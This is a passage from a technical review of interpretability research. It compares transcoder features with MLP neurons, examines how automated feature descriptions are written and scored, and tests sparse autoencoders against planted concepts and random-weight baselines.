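Researchers can also compare a transcoder with the layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 open transcoders, including two CLTs, on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different input directions produce each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They count a feature as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarities above 0.6 (0.7 in some tests) with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same unit.

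Two-thirds of the way through the models, matching features made up between 38% and 83% of all feature activations. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, the average share over the later half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 models, so the headline figure of over half does not hold for all of them. Matching features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of activations, because they fire on average over ten times as often as other features. They are generally less common in early layers, where neurons may be more polysemantic.

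Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the features that match neurons are the ones that reflect what the layer does. As part of their evidence, they trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Over 90% of the neuron-matching features in one transcoder had a close counterpart in the other. Widening the dictionary about thirtyfold, from 32,000 features to a million, only raised the number of features that recurred across seeds from about 9,800 to about 22,000. The share of these that matched neurons fell from 78% to 48%.

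The result depends heavily on the activation rule. In transcoders with about 262,000 features each, 21,000 features recurred with TopK and 67,000 with JumpReLU, but only 13,000 or 14,000 in each transcoder matched neurons. At least four-fifths of the recurring JumpReLU features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which is a serious gap because Gemma Scope's transcoders also use JumpReLU.

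Recurrence does not prove faithfulness either. Olah's memorising feature would probably appear with every seed, because memorising the repeated data point lowers the loss in every run. A more direct test is to compare how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder change as their input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this using a measure from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues' *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. It was about 0.3 for a Gemma Scope transcoder on the same layer. The neuron-matching features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons matched or outperformed the full transcoder.

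Neurons have an advantage in this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies an active neuron copies one of those terms. But this advantage is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.3 and 0.05. The test also covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to larger interventions.

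Many of the other features in their TopK transcoders had barely been trained. Their encoder vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with almost zero for neuron-matching features. When the researchers started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead, 92% still had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. The loss apparently lets many encoder vectors stay near where they began. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting values, including those that matched no neuron.

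Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The correlation does not establish this, because a feature for something that several layers build up together should not match a single neuron in one of them.

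### What the other features add

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a good test, because earlier work had traced it to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero lowers accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in an open transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, and removing only the 63 that closely match the neurons lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. That conclusion seems premature, because removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone.

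Other features combine neurons into something easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", several neurons in one layer activate, but none is specific to red. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has a feature whose strongest examples are all the word "red", and a mixture of four neurons reproduces its decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Transcoders also find features for specific two-word phrases, which single neurons do not capture. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses these combinations as units.

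Transcoders may add less in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks and use only a few per token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one, and it had a matching feature for just 25.6% of the neurons. They recommend using transcoders only when they have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out most mixture-of-experts models.

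### Two opposite results for pruned neurons

Ameisen and colleagues had also tested neurons, setting every activation below a cut-off to zero, and found that they did clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did.

Most of the difference probably comes from the linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on the output of the pruned neurons, partly to preserve the model's predictions. Without it, they got the same result as Ameisen and colleagues. On Gemma 3 4B, the uncorrected neurons changed the model's predictions a lot and had a larger reconstruction error than always guessing the average output.

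When pruning, Ameisen and colleagues applied one cut-off to the whole model, while Shabalin and Piotrowski kept a fixed number of the most active neurons in each layer. In Qwen3, typical activations grow about tenfold from early to late layers, so any single cut-off would be too strict in early layers or too lenient in late ones.

A fair comparison would train both the pruned neurons and the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions. Such training clearly helped the GPT-2 transcoders in the joint report by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The current results show that pruned neurons are a much stronger baseline than Ameisen and colleagues' test suggested, but they don't show that pruned neurons beat transcoders trained to preserve predictions.

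Neurons are still harder to interpret than transcoder features. A language model could tell neurons apart by their most strongly activating examples about as well as it could transcoder features, but it did noticeably worse with neurons when the examples covered the whole range of activations. In attribution graphs, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but TopK transcoders did not.

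### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues avoided the replacement problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their influence on subject-verb agreement, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. SAEs trained on MLP outputs needed about as many features to do the same.

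Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as "neurons". Each entry is a sum of the actual neurons' contributions, and circuits built from these entries needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better estimate of each neuron's influence. For each prompt, their method treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, much as an attribution graph does. It needs one backward pass through the model, instead of the ten they used for the older method.

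These circuits are faithful in a narrower sense than the one used in this section, because the test measures only whether the selected neurons preserve the output. Agreement is also a simple task, and the comparison was with SAEs, not transcoders.

Their second case is closer to the work on CLTs, in which Anthropic's researchers had used a CLT to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found groups of neurons for the same steps, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The two methods found the same groups in two different models, which is decent evidence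 that the steps were not an artifact of the CLT.

The neuron circuit took a lot of work to read. Tracing the Dallas question returned 257 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions.

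## How features are named and how the names are scored

Readers need accurate descriptions of a circuit's features to understand it, but training a dictionary only gives each feature a number. A language model then writes a description from example texts. On Neuronpedia, for example, feature 24625 in a transcoder for Qwen3-4B was described this way as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". That description is too broad, because the feature fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

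### From a number to a name

To name a feature, researchers first find texts on which it fires. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded where features fired in 10 million tokens of web text. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features in a typical layer never fired on this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. For each feature with enough examples, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked it for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. Snippets this short cannot reveal a pattern that spans a longer passage.

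A feature can also be named from the output tokens it affects. The model's final matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the feature's decoder vector is roughly how much the feature directly raises the token's score. Sorting the vocabulary by this number shows which next tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. The sorted list leaves out what later layers do with the feature's output, so it is usually more readable for features near the end of the model.

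A person or a language model then writes the description. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones for their attribution graphs, where they could also see each feature's connections. When Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions written from example texts alone, those by Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human did about equally well.

The last step, skipped for many published labels, is to look for counterexamples. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose several explanations for a feature, write sentences to test each one, and revise the explanations after seeing the real activations. Feature 24625 did not activate on sentences with "won't" or "don't", and the language model's revised explanation was that the feature detects the ending of "can't".

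### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, but these are a small and unusual share of all the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose top examples were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from all activation levels also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. A language model predicted which texts activated the feature with 74% accuracy using a description based on the top examples, and 93% using one based on the broader sample.

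Sampling from all levels can also hide a clear pattern. The top examples for another feature were about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them was 89% accurate. The model wrote a vague description from the wider sample, about words near prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Across more than 500 features, descriptions from wider samples scored higher on average. Descriptions from top examples were better at ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but missed more of its weaker activations.

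A feature's weaker activations are sometimes the ones that matter. In a graph of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found a relevant feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A label based on the feature's strongest examples would not explain why it appears in this graph.

### A mislabelled addition feature

Wider sampling doesn't help if all the examples share a property that isn't the trigger. Ameisen and colleagues studied a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in "36+59=". They first thought the feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 always came next in the example texts.

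They found the error by giving the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active in 1,000 cells, arranged in diagonal stripes. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 would be active in at most 200 cells, counting both orders, and these would appear as separate points.

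The difference affects the explanation of how the model adds. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input here is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. Suppose a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the feature must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though neither equals 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore cannot come directly from features for the separate numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, which includes the 6-plus-9 feature. If that feature had the wrong label, a graph would seem to show the model getting the last digit of the sum without that step.

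Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble distinguishing features for approximate sums at different levels of precision. They expect labelling to be harder still for something like refusal, where many features may differ only slightly and no grid can show every possible input.

### What triggers a feature and what it causes

The mistaken label described the effect of the 6-plus-9 feature, which raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, rather than its trigger. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a full description needs both. Their example is a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

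They compared descriptions written from activating texts with descriptions written from output words. They obtained the words either from the decoder vector, as above, or by running the model on 32 random prompts with the feature set to a high value and averaging the change in each token's score. The comparison used two tests:

- For triggers, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five.
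- For effects, the researchers had the model continue phrases such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, and then did the same with two random features. The description passed if a language model could pick out which of the three sets of texts it matched. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions written from activating texts passed the trigger test only about 57% of the time, even though one strongly activating sentence could be enough to pass. They passed the effect test 49% of the time, compared with 55 to 57% for descriptions written from output words. Combining both kinds of evidence improved each result by roughly 6 to 10 points over the best single method. Writing one description from all the raw evidence generally worked better on the trigger test, while joining separately written descriptions worked better on the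 effect test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect the format matters because a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include something that activates the feature, while a concise one is easier to match to the model's output.

They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The trigger and effect were similar in 41% of the features. In 23% they were different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the effect was a more general version of the trigger, and in 13% there was no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a larger mismatch. Trigger and effect had different meanings in 70.7% of the features whose descriptions were reliable at both ends. So a label based on triggers is a poor guide to what amplifying a feature will do, and features with similar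 triggers can have different effects.

Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by what triggers them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, but its triggers have no simple description. In their tests, features whose trigger descriptions scored low had slightly higher average scores for descriptions of their effects.

The words a feature promotes or suppresses can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built test inputs from these words for 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the input was just the start-of-text marker followed by one token, which shows that the feature can fire but is little evidence of its role in ordinary text.

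### Four ways to score a description

Most scores measure whether a second language model, the scorer, can predict a feature's activity from its description. The scores differ in what the scorer receives and what it has to predict.

| Score | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and some texts | The correlation between the scorer's predicted activation for each token and the real one | Overly broad descriptions, if the feature fires in all the texts |
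| Detection | The description and a mix of texts with and without activity | The share of texts that the scorer classifies correctly | Which token activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | The description and texts with tokens marked, some of them wrongly | The share of markings that the scorer judges correctly | Which contexts the feature needs |
| Sorting | The description and pairs of texts, one from the feature and one from a similar feature | The share of pairs in which the scorer picks the right text | Confusion with features outside the comparison |

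Simulation, the first scoring method, was introduced in work on neurons. It measures how well a scorer's predicted activations correlate with the real ones. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 3 and 1 have a correlation of 1 with them, because correlation ignores overall scale. If the scorer instead predicts 0, 0, 2 and 6, the correlation is only 0.33, even though it chose the right two tokens. The score therefore depends on relative strength as well as position. Paulo and colleagues argue that whether a sparse feature fires at all captures most of what it does, so a yes-or-no test is usually enough.

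The other reason to prefer yes-or-no tests is that they cost less than simulation. With 100 texts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer can predict all tokens at once and $18,700 if it has to go token by token.

### A detection score, worked through

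Take the description "n't contractions" for the feature that fires only on "can't". The scorer sees 10 texts that activate the feature and 10 random texts that don't. In this invented example, it classifies 9 of the activating texts and 7 of the others correctly, so the accuracy is

(9 + 7) / 20 = 0.8

Now replace the random texts with harder ones, many of which contain "don't" or "won't". Suppose the scorer's success rate on texts without activity halves, from 70% to 35%, and nothing else changes. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the accuracy becomes

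(0.90 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.625

Random texts are an easy test of a feature's description because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text seldom contains the word that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that this test cannot show whether the feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Even the original score of 0.8 looks worse when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires in 100 of every 100,000 texts. At the original rates, the scorer would correctly pick 90 of those 100 texts but wrongly pick about 30,000 others, so only 0.3% of its picks would be right.

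Lamsiyah and colleagues treat selected examples alone as weak evidence for a feature's label, and correct predictions on new texts as moderate evidence. They require counterexamples, difficult negative cases and comparisons with similar features for stronger evidence. They also note that networks with random weights can get average scores similar to those of trained networks, so a high score may not reflect anything the model has learned.

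### When the scores disagree

In the main tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while random descriptions scored about 0.51. Typical labels therefore scored about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction.

Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, while detection scores had a correlation of 0.44 with them. Human ratings of 81 descriptions matched fuzzing scores best (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Two other scores matched human ratings poorly, at 0.34 and 0.32. One measures how much a description helps a language model predict the text, and the other compares numerical representations of the description and the text.

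When scoring methods disagree about a label, the disagreement can show what is wrong with it. A feature described as verbs linking a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a correctly marked "is", but almost any English text contains such a verb, so the description didn't help it choose between texts. Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily pick out a marked web address but had trouble predicting which parts of it would activate the feature.

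The choice of score can also affect comparisons between dictionaries. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the average simulation score in Matryoshka SAEs rose from 0.57 for the outermost groups of features to 0.74 for the innermost. However, the Matryoshka SAEs slightly underperformed on fuzzing.

### Does the feature fire whenever the name applies?

If a feature called "harmful requests" fires only on harmful requests, it has high precision. If it also misses most of them, it has low sensitivity (recall). Activating examples cannot reveal low sensitivity, because they include only texts on which the feature fired. Detection with random texts is little better, because few random texts contain a harmful request.

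Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured each feature's sensitivity without a description of the feature. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate it and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts that activate the feature. They left descriptions out because, in early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. This was apparently because many automated descriptions are too general.

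In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated description test. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the texts were at fault, the researchers mixed those that hadn't activated the feature with real examples that had, and asked people to rate them without knowing which was which. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

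Tian and colleagues found that 6% of well-described features had poor sensitivity, but this figure may be too low for the whole dictionary because they had to exclude many features first. Each feature needed 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened snippets still had to activate it. For million-feature dictionaries, these requirements removed 79% of the sampled features, probably including many of the rarer and more context-dependent ones.

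Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, in Gemma Scope and in seven other kinds of SAE. Absorption also increases with width and would produce this pattern. Better labelling cannot fix a feature with low sensitivity. If a feature fires on an arbitrary subset of harmful requests, for example, no short description will accurately identify that subset.

### One name for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fail to distinguish it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Only 235 of the labels were different, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. On average, a label narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about seven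 equally likely features.

The sample probably exaggerates the problem for dictionaries in general. The most common labels concern plurals and verb agreement, so the experts labelled many features from one small area of grammar. Some features with the same label may represent the same concept in successive layers. But the experts' notes record real differences that the labels omit. Some "plural nouns" features fired in algebra, some in scientific text, and others in several languages.

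Detection cannot expose this problem, because it tests one feature at a time. Two features that fire on the same texts and have the same description get the same score, and it can be high. McCann therefore proposes a sorting score, which compares a feature f with its neighbours, the features that fire on the most similar texts. For each neighbour g, the scorer sees a text that activates only f and a text that activates only g, and uses f's description to estimate how likely each is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher estimate.

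If feature f fires on plural nouns in algebra and feature g on plural nouns in scientific text, the description "plural nouns" should score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score much higher. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. It still needs testing on real features with a language model as the scorer.

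McCann's alternative, which needs less compute, divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101, which seems too large a penalty because the label may be accurate for all 101 features.

### Agents that test their own explanations

Since late 2025, several groups have built agents that propose descriptions, run experiments on the feature and revise the descriptions. One of these is the method of Han and colleagues, which corrected the "can't" label. They compared it with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three language models, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions for both. Averaged over the twelve layers, the score for generating new texts that activate the feature was 0.59 with their method and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's. The score for predicting activity on existing texts was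 0.71 with their method and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's. Their agent keeps explanations whose test sentences activate the feature, so it selects for the ability measured by the first score, where the gain was larger.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. One feature's initial label was about expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but the tests showed that its main trigger was informal French. For another feature, explanations about program code and scientific text did similarly well, so their agent marked the feature as polysemantic and reported both.

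A revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five explanations were equally good. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and the individual corrections are more convincing.

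Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, writes texts that fit a description and near misses that fall just outside it. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't. A low share reduces this score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.35 give 0.50 instead of 0.625. On 100 features from Gemma Scope, DAFI scored 91.4% and Han and colleagues' agent scored 78.3%. For descriptions of effects, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for descriptions based on a single list of changed output words.

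DAFI had an advantage in both comparisons because it revised its descriptions for up to ten rounds using the same measures that determined the final scores. Evaluating effects also relied on a language model's judgement, although a second language model agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions. Two researchers rated how well 40 explanations connected triggers with effects, and their ratings mostly agreed with the automated scores.

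DAFI's careful testing used about 758,000 tokens per feature, roughly 157 times as many as the output-word method. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 12 billion tokens, so researchers are more likely to use agents on the few dozen features in an attribution graph than on a whole dictionary.

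## Tests against known answers and random baselines

Researchers often take high scores for interpretability, probing or editing as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's concepts. A score supports that conclusion only if a dictionary that had missed the concepts would have scored lower. Suppose 90% of good dictionaries pass a test, but so do 85% of useless ones. If a dictionary had a 50% chance of being good before the test, passing raises that chance only to about 51% (0.90 divided by 1.75).

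Researchers can test whether a score falls when it should in two ways. They can plant known concepts in artificial data and check whether the dictionaries that score well have found them. They can also replace trained weights with random ones, in either the dictionary or the language model, and check whether the score drops.

### Planted concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions, each with a strength near 1. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the vectors, each with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match how the data was made. They counted a direction as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

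When all concepts were equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts. BatchTopK found 3. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 features on every input, recovered 99.9% of the concepts.

In a second version, the frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million vectors to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

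A wrong dictionary can reconstruct vectors well partly because, when directions far outnumber dimensions, there are many good reconstructions besides the true one. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it, so a feature pointing that way can remove 0.33², or 11%, of the vector's squared length. If 20 features each removed 11% of what was left, only about 10% would remain, though a real encoder chooses its features less effectively than this.

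This crowding also makes the test very difficult. A typical planted direction has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. The figure is 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, the larger benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who estimate that a billion concepts would produce the same figure in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be harder still, because their planted concepts occur independently. Correlations between real concepts do add difficulty, but the planted directions are probably much more crowded than those in a real model.

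TopK's success shows that the directions were recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on active features leaves training less room to find alternatives. But BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in applying that limit across a batch instead of to each input, so a gap between 99.9% and 0.1% looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what the design can represent.

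### A more realistic benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two-thirds of the concepts form trees, in which a narrow concept can occur only when its broader parent does (as "golden retriever" implies "dog"). Some concepts are also correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because a language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has features.

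No SAE came close to a perfect result. When the researchers used each feature as a detector for its best-matching concept, the best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple probes trained on the same vectors. The probes had labels to learn from, unlike the SAEs, but their success shows that the vectors contained the information needed to detect the concepts. Every planted concept is a direction, so the failures can't be due to concepts that need a plane or a curve. Some of the failures are due to the shortage of features, which encourages hedging.

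The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time by choosing whichever best fits the part not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering concepts. When the researchers represented the same concepts in fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more and recovered the concepts less well. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to lower their error.

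Recovery rates also depend on how researchers train and score the dictionaries. On this benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK was clearly best, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.64 at 20 active features, and Matryoshka was worst, with 0.31. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such percentages as a common recovery rate, since they come from different data, designs and matching rules.

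### The wrong L0

Korznikov and colleagues could give their first set of SAEs the correct L0, but nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. For *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made synthetic data from 50 correlated concepts whose directions were at right angles, with 11 active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with different L0s on it. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every concept. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some concepts together but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts.

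These mixtures have a lower loss than the correct dictionary. With five features active, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing the two by reconstruction would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error, so small training steps lead away from it. In a smaller test with two concepts active on average, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it when L0 was 1.8.

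Correcting L0 later doesn't always help. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 and rose gradually to 11 kept many wrong features, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones. Starting too high is apparently safer than starting too low.

Their measure for choosing L0 is the average overlap between pairs of decoder vectors, ignoring sign. Features that mix the same concepts point in similar directions, so the overlap should be smallest near the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and many public dictionaries have an L0 under 100. But in one Gemma layer the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at identifying the best one.

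### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A language model has no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to random baselines. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Alongside the ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns freely.
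- **Nearly frozen decoder:** each decoder vector may move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.

The main results look bad for trained dictionaries because the best baseline scored about as well as the fully trained SAE. On automated interpretability, the baseline scored 0.87 and the SAE 0.90. On probing with a single feature, the baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests editing one fact about a subject without changing others, the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

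These interpretability and editing scores come from the nearly frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from a frozen decoder whose random vectors follow the overall spread of the real activations. Neither baseline did well on all three measures, since the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and the frozen one scored 0.55 on editing.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. It includes two stricter versions of the nearly frozen decoder. The second column is the maximum length the learned part of a decoder vector can have when the whole vector has length 1.

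| Dictionary | Learned part of decoder vector | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within 0.80 of its start | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, following the activations | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
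| Frozen encoder | No limit | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How random is a nearly frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a nearly frozen decoder can represent the model's concepts only by luck. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting vectors having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct but does not establish their conclusion, because a decoder vector can carry a lot of information about a concept at a lower cosine similarity.

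Let r be the random starting vector and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the decoder vector

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training is free to choose u. A concept's direction will be almost at right angles to r in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so d can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

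The random parts also tend to cancel. Suppose ten features with the same u are active at a strength of 1. Their learned parts add up to a vector of length 6, while their random parts point in unrelated directions and add up to a vector of length only about 2.5 (0.8 times the square root of 10). Calling this baseline "random" is therefore misleading.

The table supports the view that small learned parts account for much of the performance. Allowing a uniformly random decoder to learn a part of length only 0.31 raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68.

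The probing score, by contrast, was no better with nearly frozen decoders than with completely frozen ones. This is probably because probing depends on when features fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trained freely in all of these baselines. Interpretability scores also depend on when features fire. Neither test measures much about the decoder, so freezing it barely lowers their scores.

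The frozen encoder is a better baseline for both tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and its probing score was 0.64, still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will track a concept like sentiment by chance, and the probing test picks out the best one.

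Their study also found that after 5% of a JumpReLU SAE's ordinary training, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random vectors. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder encoder vectors hardly move during training. But the stricter baselines show that small adjustments to every vector can amount to a lot of learning.

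### Consequences for the tests and for the dictionaries

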